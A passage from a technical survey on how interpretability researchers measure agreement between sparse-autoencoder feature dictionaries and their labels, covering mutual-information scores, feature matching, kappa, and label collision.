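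$$\text{NMI}_{\text{one-sided}} = \frac{I(\text{reference};\text{candidate})}{H(\text{reference})}$$

B then scores 1 and E scores 0.81. For a reduced measure, the denominator is the reduced information of the reference with itself, which the table above already uses. B still scores higher than E under the improved code, 0.67 to 0.53.

Whether this ordering is better depends on what the score is for. E has one feature out of place, while B splits every subject in half. A researcher who wants to know how much of A can be recovered from another labeling should prefer B, but one who wants to know how similar the two groupings look could reasonably prefer E. The Jaccard index is higher for E (0.68) than for B (0.33). *NMINE* draws much the same distinction between measuring mutual similarity and measuring how much of a reference another variable recovers.

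The two repairs also need to be made together. Dividing ordinary mutual information by A's entropy alone gives D a perfect score, which is worse than the 0.61 it gets when the denominator is the arithmetic mean of the two entropies. The symmetric denominator penalizes D for its high entropy, so dropping it without also subtracting the information needed to specify the contingency table removes the only check on labels that are too fine.

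### When neither labeler is the reference

Two language models that label the same dictionary have equal standing, and so do two training runs with different seeds. The charge for the table still applies, because its cost doesn't depend on either labeling being true. The one-sided denominator is harder to justify. Jerdee and colleagues suggest a symmetric version for this situation, which adds the reduced information in both directions and divides by the sum of the two self-comparisons:

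$$\frac{I(A;B) + I(B;A)}{I(A;A) + I(B;B)}$$

Both directions are needed because the improved code treats rows and columns differently. A and B score 0.43, between the 0.67 obtained with A as the reference and the 0.21 obtained with B. C and D both score 0 against A. But the denominator again varies from pair to pair, so when three labelers are compared two at a time, the highest score may be due partly to that pair's entropies. It therefore makes sense to report each labeling's number of groups and entropy alongside the scores.

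Researchers who compare repeated runs generally use the ordinary symmetric score. *Efficient and Generalizable Archetypal Analysis for Discrete Data* (2026) uses it for a method that describes each object as a mixture of a few extreme types, and treats a high score between runs from different random starts as a sign of a stable solution. It fills the table with products of membership shares, so an object can belong partly to several types. This would be useful for features that need more than one label. But if every object is split evenly between the same two types, two identical runs score 0, because each cell of the table equals the value expected if the runs were independent.

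Labeling D's reduced information with itself is zero, so the one-sided score is zero divided by zero when D is the reference. As with pair counting, one-off labels like D's have to be merged before the score is computed.

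## View three: dictionaries agree when their features can be paired off

All the indices so far start from a contingency table, which needs two labelings of the same objects. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds don't share a set of labeled objects, because their feature numbers don't correspond, so we have to link the dictionaries before we can build the table.

### Finding something to compare

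Two dictionaries could be compared through the text they are run on. For each dictionary, a researcher could label every token with the feature that fires most strongly on it. This would divide the tokens into groups that don't overlap, and the Rand index or mutual information could then compare the two groupings without anyone having to decide which features correspond. But this would discard most of what an SAE computes, because many features fire on each token and only the strongest would count.

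Most researchers instead pair the features first and then measure how similar the features in each pair are. The pairing can still use the text, as in the study by Bricken and colleagues, but more often it uses the features' directions, which researchers can compare without running any text through the network. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods by pairing directions and then by pairing features that fire on the same inputs, and the methods ranked in the same order both times. This suggests that the choice of pairing procedure matters little for ranking methods, although the two procedures may still pair different features.

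### From a table of cosines to a score

Pairing by direction starts with a table. It has a row for each feature of one dictionary, a column for each feature of the other, and in each cell the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Here is a small example, with features X1 to X3 from one run and Y1 to Y3 from another:

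| | Y1 | Y2 | Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X1** | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| **X2** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **X3** | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The nearest-neighbor rule matches each feature in the first dictionary to the closest feature in the second. It matches X1 and X2 to Y1, and X3 to Y3, leaving Y2 unmatched.

The stricter rule allows each feature only one partner and selects the assignment with the highest total cosine. Of the six possible assignments for three features, the best pairs X1 with Y2, X2 with Y1 and X3 with Y3, for a total of 1.85. It doesn't pair X1 with Y1, even though they are the closest pair in the table, because that would leave X2 paired with Y2 at 0.30 and reduce the total to 1.60.

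Dictionaries with thousands of features have too many possible assignments to try them all. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds the best one in time that grows with the cube of the number of features. In the experiments in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), matching dictionaries of 65,536 features took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor.

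Researchers then turn the pairs into one of three scores. The mean maximum cosine averages the nearest-neighbor values:

$$\text{MMC}(D,D') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Here $d_i$ and $d'_j$ are the directions in the two dictionaries and $m$ is the number of features in the first. Song and colleagues average over the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ instead, and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC):

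$$\text{PW-MCC}(D,D') = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions count as a perfect match. The name "MCC" can mislead, because Choi and colleagues use it for the correlation between the activations of matched features.

The third score is the fraction of features with a close enough partner. The usual cutoff is a cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees.

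| Rule | Mean cosine | Fraction at 0.7 or above |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.62 | 1/3 |
| Nearest neighbor, starting from X | 0.72 | 2/3 |
| Nearest neighbor, starting from Y | 0.63 | 1/3 |

The nearest-neighbor scores depend on which dictionary comes first. They can also be too high, because one feature can be the match for many. In real dictionaries, the two rules give much closer results than in this example. Paulo and Belrose found that the Hungarian algorithm pairs the vast majority of features with their nearest neighbor, and that the fraction they counted as shared was almost the same under both rules. They still prefer the one-to-one rule on principle.

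With more than two runs, the nearest-neighbor rule also gives each feature a score. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes one run as an anchor and computes the share of the other runs that contain a direction within 0.7 of a given feature. That share estimates the probability that the feature would reappear in a new run.

### How many features reappear

In the study that most later work cites, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward block of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed. Both were TopK SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest coefficients on each token, for a fixed $k$.

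Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the features' encoder vectors and once on their decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

By this definition, 42 percent of the features were shared. The cosines fell into two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. The average cosine was 0.72 when the encoder and decoder matchings gave a feature the same partner, and 0.33 when they gave it different partners. Counting matches is reasonable because a cutoff between the clusters separates the two kinds of pair.

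In a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, only 30 percent of the features were shared. That comparison changes both the network and the dictionary size, but when Paulo and Belrose varied the size on Pythia alone, larger dictionaries again overlapped less. Overlap fell as more features were active per token and rose with longer training. It was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest and last ones.

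Overlap also depended on the SAE's architecture. On GPT-2, older designs that encourage sparsity by penalizing the coefficients overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found more than 90 percent of features shared between GPT-2 runs, but they used smaller dictionaries and the older design.

Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Paulo and Belrose trained seven further SAEs on Pythia, and about 35 percent of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted their results levels off above zero, which suggests that some features would never reappear, though nine runs are few for such an extrapolation.

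Some of the unmatched features, which Paulo and Belrose first called orphans, had clear meanings. Paulo and Belrose ran the explainer-and-scorer pipeline of Paulo and colleagues on every feature in two of the dictionaries. The scorer's average accuracy was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Features found in more runs had better explanations on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its partner in the other run fired on fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair because its two scores were so different, so the example shows that a clear feature can be missing from a run but not how often this happens.

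They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. The result supports the point about completeness, since no single run can be complete if one run misses clear features that another finds. But low overlap alone does not show whether either dictionary is useful.

### The case for a standard score

In *Position* (2025), an early version of their paper, Song and colleagues responded that low consistency is a problem researchers can work on and should measure routinely. Their main argument is that people and language models spend a lot of effort labeling features, and have to start again after every training run if the features change. Methods that steer a model, or remove knowledge from it, by changing particular features also assume that those features are more than accidents of one random seed. Song and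 colleagues therefore want researchers to report PW-MCC alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. They say two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate.

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose two dictionaries rebuild the data perfectly with at most $k$ features active at a time, and that in each dictionary different sets of coefficients always produce different outputs. If the data are varied enough, the dictionaries must then be the same apart from the order and scale of their features. Real SAEs don't rebuild activations perfectly, and nobody can check whether the data are varied enough, so they treat high scores on real models as evidence only of approximate consistency.

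To test whether agreement between runs tracks correctness, they generated data from 16 known directions in an eight-dimensional space, with three active at a time, and trained 16-feature SAEs on it from five seeds. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true directions, while the standard design scored 0.63. PW-MCC behaved like a good proxy for this score, rising and falling with it during training and ending at a similar value.

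This worked less well when the dictionary was the wrong size:

| Learned features | True features | Score against the truth | Score between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many features as needed, each run recovered the true directions well, but the extra features differed between runs. Lower agreement therefore doesn't always mean that a run has failed to find the real features. In synthetic tests, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between agreement across runs and recovery of the true directions. However, the data in both studies were sums of a few fixed directions, which is an assumption for a language model.

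Song and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on Pythia 160M, using seven designs. TopK SAEs reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This isn't directly comparable to the 42 percent, because PW-MCC is an average cosine and the 42 percent is a fraction that passes a strict test. The dictionaries were also half the size of those behind the 42 percent and came from a different part of the network. Song and colleagues chose the settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so 0.80 shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than how consistent a typical SAE is.

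The two studies' results also differ on architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK to be among the most consistent designs, while Paulo and Belrose found it less consistent than the alternative. Differences in tuning may explain this, since Song and colleagues tuned every design for consistency, but neither study tested this.

Agreement also varies widely around the average of 0.80. The rarest features, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most common. Agreement on a rare concept is therefore likely to be lower than the overall average.

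Song and colleagues then checked whether features with similar directions also get similar labels. They generated an explanation for each feature in two runs and had a language model rate the similarity of the two explanations in 20 pairs from each range of cosines, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Cosine between matched features | Number of pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07–0.11 | 34 | 1.7 |
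| 0.11–0.20 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.20–0.34 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.34–0.58 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.58–1.00 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

This is good evidence that features with matched directions usually have matching labels. But 83 percent of the pairs are in the top range, which is too wide to show whether labels start to differ at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9. The table therefore doesn't show whether 0.7 is a sensible cutoff. Song and colleagues also warn that consistent features can have plausible but wrong explanations.

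### Attempts to raise agreement

Several groups have since tried to make dictionaries more consistent. The simplest approach is to train on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the fraction of features shared with the reference, by Paulo and Belrose's definition, rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction is a poor guide to whether features are reproducible. Two of the paper's three example pairs of matched features have the same feature number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely with different starting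 weights, so the runs probably shared a seed, and independent runs might overlap less.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, the fraction of live features that met the strict definition rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent. However, the penalty also disabled about 90 percent of the features. In one case only 1,699 of 16,384 features stayed live, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the change in percentages implies. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a more suitable dictionary size.

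Another approach changes the encoder. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that in a standard SAE the encoder and decoder vectors of many features are nearly at right angles. They forced the inner product of the two vectors to equal one for every feature. This raised nearest-neighbor similarity between runs throughout training on Gemma 2 2B and almost eliminated features that never fire.

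Choi and colleagues removed the encoder in their method, ConSDL. For each input, ConSDL searches for the best coefficients given the current dictionary and then updates the dictionary. Across 36 configurations on four small vision and language models, the average cosine between matched features was 0.84. This was 17.6 percent higher than the average of six other methods but only 1.9 percent higher than the best of them. The gain was larger on a measure of how strongly the matched features fired on the same inputs, where ConSDL beat the best alternative by 13.3 percent. The search adds computation to training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

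Any method can look consistent when its runs start from the same weights. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to all its runs sharing the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about a study that matched features across layers using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. Gemma Scope's developers told them that every SAE in the collection had the same seed.

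### The same dictionaries can give very different scores

The most common objection to these scores is that they depend heavily on the rule for pairing features. Jedryszek and Crook also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48 percent of features had a neighbor with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7 percent met the strict definition, which also uses the encoder. A paper could report either number as the fraction of features that two runs share.

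Ghosh and colleagues similarly found that matched features are not always close. An assignment has to give every feature a partner, even when no good one exists. In their smallest run, the encoder and decoder matchings assigned the same partner to 67 percent of features, but the average decoder cosine was only 0.45. In one example from another SAE, both matchings paired a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

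Reporting several cutoffs makes the choice of rule more visible. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physics equations, plans to report the fraction of matched features with a cosine above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, as well as the mean and median cosine.

Duplicates can also raise the average. If two runs both produce many copies of the same direction, each copy has a close match in the other dictionary. Choi and colleagues saw this when they removed their method's penalty on features that are too similar. Without the penalty, a dictionary of 12,288 features trained on the vision model CLIP had 5,564 duplicates and an average cosine of 0.85. With the penalty, it had one duplicate and an average of 0.78. The dictionary with the lower score is the more useful one, so a consistency score should be reported with a count of duplicates.

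A more basic objection is that two features can have the same direction but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision models by removing a feature, then separately removing the feature matched to it from another training run, and comparing how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when one dictionary had random directions.

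The usual cutoff was necessary but not sufficient. No pair passed unless both its encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7, but many pairs above that level failed:

| Model and layer | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 2,016 | 89% |

A short formula explains why. At the layer where the features act, the squared difference between what two features contribute, relative to the squared size of the first contribution, is

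$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ measures how similarly the features fire across the inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their strengths. Even if two features fire identically and equally strongly, so that $\rho = r = 1$, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves a difference of 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. The cosine would have to be at least 0.875.

Directions still help predict which pairs will pass. Li's best cutoffs for this were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, and the resulting rule was wrong for at most 3.4 percent of pairs. The usual decoder cutoff is therefore too low for anyone who wants to replace a feature with its partner, at least in these models.

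### Separately trained networks

All of these comparisons are between SAEs trained on the same network, where a direction means the same thing for both dictionaries. Researchers also match SAEs from separately trained networks to see whether the networks learned the same features. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that high decoder similarity can be misleading in that case.

McCann used nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds, along with a much smaller network that tracks nested brackets. About 98 percent of features had a counterpart in the other network with a decoder cosine above 0.5, a looser cutoff than the usual 0.7, and the average nearest-neighbor cosine on Pythia was between 0.91 and 0.93. But although the decoders seemed to match, the encoder from one network did not work on another network's activations, and the SAE's reconstruction was usually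 worse than predicting the average activation.

McCann fixed this with a single rotation, chosen to best align the two networks' activations on the same texts and applied before running the SAE. The SAE then explained between 85 and 99 percent of the variance on Pythia. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, as if each network had learned the same representation in its own arbitrary coordinates. McCann therefore recommends reporting decoder similarity together with reconstruction before and after the rotation.

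The failure to transfer is strong evidence against relying on decoder cosines alone across networks. The explanation is less secure, because a random rotation between the two networks should also rotate the decoder directions, making their cosines close to zero instead of above 0.9. The cosines could be this high because the SAEs started from the same weights and changed little during training, in which case the high values would reflect the starting weights and not shared features.

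Good reconstruction after the rotation is also limited evidence that the features match. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a shorter account of the work, McCann reports that the SAEs explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance even in random noise with the same average and correlations as real activations. So a rotation that matches those statistics could restore reconstruction whether or not the individual features correspond. McCann has tested networks of up to about 70 million parameters, and says the main remaining test is on models with more than 10 billion.

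## View four: labels agree when they make the same predictions

On the fourth view, two labels agree to the extent that they lead to the same predictions about where a feature fires. For example, one labeler might describe a feature as "plural nouns" and another might describe it as "words ending in -s". The labels have no words in common, but they lead to many of the same predictions because most English plurals end in -s.

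A researcher can compare predictions one feature at a time, without grouping features, so this view also works for labelers who never reuse a label.

### Comparing the words

The simplest test is whether the two labels are identical strings. It misses every synonym, even within a single set of labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analyzed 722 features with hand-written labels. In that set, "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" are separate labels, covering 41 features in total, although they probably mean the same thing. Identical labels can also hide differences between features. The annotator's notes on features labeled "plural nouns" variously mention algebra, scientific writing and multiple languages.

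Another option is to have a model turn each label into a vector (an embedding) and compute the cosine between the two vectors. This catches many synonyms, but labels on the same subject can have similar embeddings even when they make opposite predictions. For example, "singular verbs" and "plural verbs" differ by one word but rarely apply to the same token. *SFAL* (Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings to check a whole labeling against the network's activity. For each feature, it measures how well the features with similar labels match the features that tend to fire along with it. This takes less compute than asking a model to score every label, but two labelings could do equally well on this test and still describe individual features differently.

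A language model can also read both labels and judge whether they agree. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters to describe a feature from its direction alone, then compared its descriptions with Neuronpedia's labels, which come from example texts on which the feature fires. The judge model found agreement on 52.3 percent of 1,000 features, 56.1 percent of another 1,000 that met a stricter quality standard, and 80.5 percent of 200 that met the same standard but came from the low-numbered part of the dictionary. The result therefore depends heavily on which features the researchers choose.

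The amount of agreement also depends on the judge's instructions. The judge was told to count two labels as agreeing if they were synonyms, overlapped strongly, or had a strong direct association, or if one was a subset of the other. Under these rules, "forever" could agree with "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the first is a single word and the second a broad idea. A judge that accepted only synonyms would probably find less agreement.

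The two labelers weren't independent either. The Gemma model was trained on 48,000 Neuronpedia labels for other features in the same dictionary, so some of the agreement may come from imitating Neuronpedia's style. The test features had also passed a filter for clear patterns and accurate labels. Before building this filter, Meng and colleagues inspected 200 random features from another layer by hand. For 155 of them, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern, and Neuronpedia's label was accurate for only 23 of the other 45. Labelers may disagree about many features because those features have no clear pattern to describe.

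### Comparing the predictions

Comparing predictions avoids deciding which phrases are synonyms. A researcher asks a model which texts in a set should make a feature fire, once for each of two labels, and compares the two lists of answers. Jiang and colleagues use a prompt that could produce such lists. It contains one text and many feature labels, and the model answers 1 or 0 for each label. Because of the cost, they ran it on only 1,000 of their 5,000 texts. Under the prompt's instructions, a feature counts as present even when the text is only related to its concept, which would make similar labels look more alike than a stricter rule would.

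Agreement also depends on how much text each prediction covers. For the sentence "The dogs chased the children past a bus", the labels "plural nouns" and "words ending in -s" both predict that the feature fires somewhere in the sentence. Word by word, "plural nouns" predicts firing on "dogs" and "children", while "words ending in -s" predicts it on "dogs" and "bus", so the labels share only one of three predicted firings.

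The common methods for testing labels differ in this respect. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes three. In detection, a model uses the label to predict whether the feature fires on any token in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature fires on a highlighted token. In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. Detection would miss the difference between these two labels in most passages, but fuzzing and simulation could reveal it.

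Comparing the two labels' scores on such a test isn't enough to show how often their predictions match. If each label leads to the right prediction for 80 of 100 passages, the two may lead to the same 20 mistakes and agree on every passage, or to completely different mistakes and agree on only 60.

### Cohen's kappa and rare features

Raw agreement is misleading when a feature rarely fires. Suppose two labels each predict firings on 10 of 1,000 passages, and five of these passages are the same. The labels agree on those five passages and on the 985 where neither predicts a firing, so they agree 99 percent of the time even though they share only half of their predicted firings.

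Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected from unrelated predictions, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two unrelated labels that each predict a firing 1 percent of the time would both predict one on $0.01 \times 0.01$ of passages and neither would on $0.99 \times 0.99$. This makes $p_e$ 0.9802, and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.99 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} = 0.49$$

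A simpler measure is the overlap, or Jaccard index, which is the number of passages where both labels predict a firing divided by the number where at least one does. Here that is 5 out of 15, or one third.

| Predicted by first label | Predicted by second label | Shared | Raw agreement | Kappa | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 99% | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 98% | −0.01 | 0 |
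| 10 | 20 | 10 | 99% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 500 | 495 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Three of these rows have the same raw agreement, because the labels differ on ten passages in each, but they have different kappa values. When firings are rare, kappa is close to twice the number of firings both labels predict, divided by the sum of the two labels' predicted firings, which is 10/20 in the first row. The many passages where neither label predicts a firing then have almost no effect on kappa.

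*Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors*, a review of research on education data, recommends kappa when one class is much rarer than the other. It also lists the widely used bands that Landis and Koch proposed for describing kappa. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect".

But kappa can be hard to interpret when one answer dominates. In *Automated Detection of HONcode Website Conformity Compared to Manual Detection*, reviewers judged health websites against quality criteria. On one criterion they agreed 79.63 percent of the time, but a related form of kappa was −0.113, and the paper concludes that kappa was the wrong statistic for that criterion. For a rare feature, a low kappa usually does mean that the labels disagree about when the feature fires, since most of the raw agreement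 comes from passages where neither label predicts that the feature will fire. However, kappa then depends on very few passages. If the two labels in the first row shared six firings instead of five, kappa would rise from 0.49 to 0.60. Adding passages on which the feature fires would make the estimate more stable, but it would also change kappa, because the agreement expected by chance depends on how common firings are in the sample.

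*Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* compares kappa with the correlation coefficient. For two labels, the choice between them often makes little difference. They are equal when both labels predict the same number of firings. When one label's predictions include all of the other's, the two measures rise and fall together and differ by at most about 0.13. In the third row of the table, for example, the correlation is 0.70 and kappa is 0.66. Kappa computed on pairs of features instead of passages equals the adjusted Rand index, which compares groupings.

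### Checking that the labels cause the agreement

Two labels can seem to make the same predictions because the model applying them relies on something other than the labels. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes a possible source of this problem in Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests. The passages on which a feature fires are 17 tokens long, and the feature usually fires most strongly on the middle token. For 500 random GPT-2 features, Chen tried a rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the middle token was highlighted. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on firing and non-firing examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

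Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were highlighted, and the rule's score falls to 0.880 if the highlights in non-firing examples are random. There is also little evidence that the language models used this shortcut, since only 16 examples per model could reveal it and the models rarely followed it in those. But if a model did rely on such a shortcut, any two labels would appear to agree.

A simple control is to swap labels between features. On passages cut at random points, one model's predictions for 49 features correlated with the real firings at 0.331 when it used the right labels and at 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. A comparison of two labelers needs a similar baseline, which is how often their predictions match when one label belongs to a different feature.

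Paraphrases provide an upper baseline for agreement. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) scores each label and three paraphrases of it on the same passages. A paraphrase should keep the meaning, so any change in the predictions shows how much the wording matters, and two labelers shouldn't be expected to agree more closely than a label and its paraphrase. But the same model wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may make the differences look too small. The paper also gives two labelers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, the same ten passages for each feature, which avoids a problem in the comparison by Kim and colleagues, whose labelers worked from different inputs.

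### One label on many features

A label that makes good predictions may still fit many features equally well. McCann calls this descriptive collision and measured it in the labels of 722 features from Sparse Feature Circuits, a project that traced how features in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M contribute to particular tasks. The features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1 percent share a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", is used for 101 features.

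McCann also calculated how much a label helps to identify its feature. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722$, or 9.50 bits. The labels provide 70 percent of that, 6.65 bits, which is the entropy of the labeling. The missing 2.85 bits equal an even choice among about seven features, and the label "plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of those bits. A high value isn't necessarily good, because a labeling like D, which gives every feature a unique label, would reach the maximum.

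Labels would probably repeat less often in a random sample of the dictionary's features, which would cover more varied subjects. The labeled features came from circuits for related tasks, several of them about grammar. The 15 most common labels, which cover 326 features, all concern singular and plural forms or gendered words.

Of the 106 labels used more than once, 60 appear in at least two layers, and "plural nouns" appears at 18 places in the two models. McCann argues that features in different layers cannot be the same feature, so a shared label fails to identify them. But knowing a feature's layer already narrows down which feature it is, and two layers may well represent the same concept. Repeats within a single place are stronger evidence that labels fail to identify features. Examples include ten features labeled "she" and nine labeled "he", each group in one component of one layer.

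The feature counts also contain a small error or omission. McCann gives 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, with one duplicate removed, which makes 746, not 722. The missing 24 features are too few to change the overall result much.

The bigger limitation for measuring agreement is that each feature has only one label, so the study measures how often labels repeat but not whether a second person would have chosen the same ones. McCann expects automated labelers to repeat labels at least as often but hasn't measured this. If these labelers write longer labels, exact repeats could be rarer even when the labels are just as vague.

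### Merging near-synonyms needs a cutoff

McCann counts two labels as different unless they match exactly. A researcher who merges near-synonyms first has to choose a cutoff for how similar two labels must be, and that cutoff sets the granularity of the partition. Merging some of McCann's most common labels shows the effect:

| Labels merged | Different labels | Largest group | Information, in bits |
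|---|---|---|---|
| None | 235 | 101 | 6.65 |
| Three wordings for plural verbs | 233 | 101 | 6.56 |
| Also five labels for plural nouns | 229 | 193 | 6.05 |

The first merger seems safe because the three labels mean almost the same thing. The second merges "plural nouns" with "plural animate nouns", "plural inanimate nouns", "plural NPs" (noun phrases) and "plural subjects". These labels are related, but an annotator who wrote "animate" and "inanimate" presumably saw a difference.

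Pair counting is especially sensitive to this choice. The 193 features in those five groups form 6,175 pairs with a shared label before the second merger and 18,528 after it. If two researchers started with identical labels for these features and only one made the second merger, the Jaccard index between their partitions would be 0.33. A comparison of two labelers should therefore use the same cutoff for both and report results at several cutoffs.

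### Telling a feature from its neighbors

A detection score can't show that a label fits many features, because it tests one feature at a time. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 on one feature, it may score just as well on 100 others. McCann gives a short proof that two features with the same label and the same firings on the test passages must receive the same score. This is true but not very informative, since no score based only on those passages could distinguish the two features. A more practical claim is that features with the same label usually fire on similar texts, which McCann considers likely but didn't test. A label that is too broad can still lose points in a detection test, but only if the test includes passages that fit the label but don't make the feature fire.

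McCann suggests two remedies. The easier one divides the detection score by the number of features with the same label, which would turn 0.95 for "plural nouns" into 0.009. This penalizes a label for being common even when it is accurate, and the penalty grows as researchers label more features. A labeler could also avoid the penalty by changing a word in the label.

The better remedy is the discrimination score, which tests whether a label separates its feature from similar ones:

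1. Find the $k$ features that fire on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each of these neighbors, sample pairs of texts. One text, $t^+$, fires the original feature but not the neighbor, and the other, $t^-$, fires the neighbor but not the original feature.
3. Give a judge model the original feature's label and ask how likely the feature is to fire on each text.
4. Calculate how often the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability.

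If $J$ is the judge's probability, the score is

$$S_{\text{disc}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

where the sum covers the neighbors $g$. A label that describes the feature and its neighbors equally well should score about 0.5. In this formula, however, a tie counts as a failure, so a judge that often gives both texts the same probability would push the score below 0.5 unless ties counted as half. With eight neighbors and four pairs for each, McCann estimates the cost at about 32 times that of a detection score. McCann hasn't yet run the test, so nobody knows how real labels would do or how much the choice of neighbors matters.

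Others have used similar tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has people read a label and choose which of two texts with similar meanings fires the feature. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have a model write prompts that should fire the feature according to its label, and closely related prompts that should not. They run both sets through the network and take the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a label that covers every firing still scores low if it is too broad.

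Such texts would also test agreement between labelers more strictly. Suppose one labeler writes "plural nouns" and another writes "plural nouns in scientific writing". If few of the test passages contain plural nouns outside scientific writing, the labels will make nearly the same predictions. Passages on which similar features fire are more likely to reveal the difference.

### Agreement on ratings and agreement on meaning

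Several studies report high agreement, but they rarely compare what the labels mean. Paulo and Belrose gave people and models four passages on which a feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and asked them to find the odd one out. Liu and colleagues had two researchers review an AI agent's interpretations. In *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people and GPT-5-mini each predicted where features would fire. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compared a language model's judgments with a rule that uses only the network's weights.

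| Study | Raters | Sample | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two people | 40 features | Which passage is the odd one out | Correlation of 0.87 between accuracy scores |
| Liu and colleagues | Two researchers | 40 features | Plausibility, from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa of 0.84 |
| Liu and colleagues | Two researchers | 40 features | Type of relation | Kappa of 0.58 |
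| Jin and colleagues | Three people, each compared with GPT-5-mini | 30 features, 450 predictions per person | Where the feature fires | 97.3% of predictions |
| Liu and Deng | A rule and a Llama model | 2,000 features per layer | Whether the feature's top tokens belong together | Mean kappa of 0.83 |

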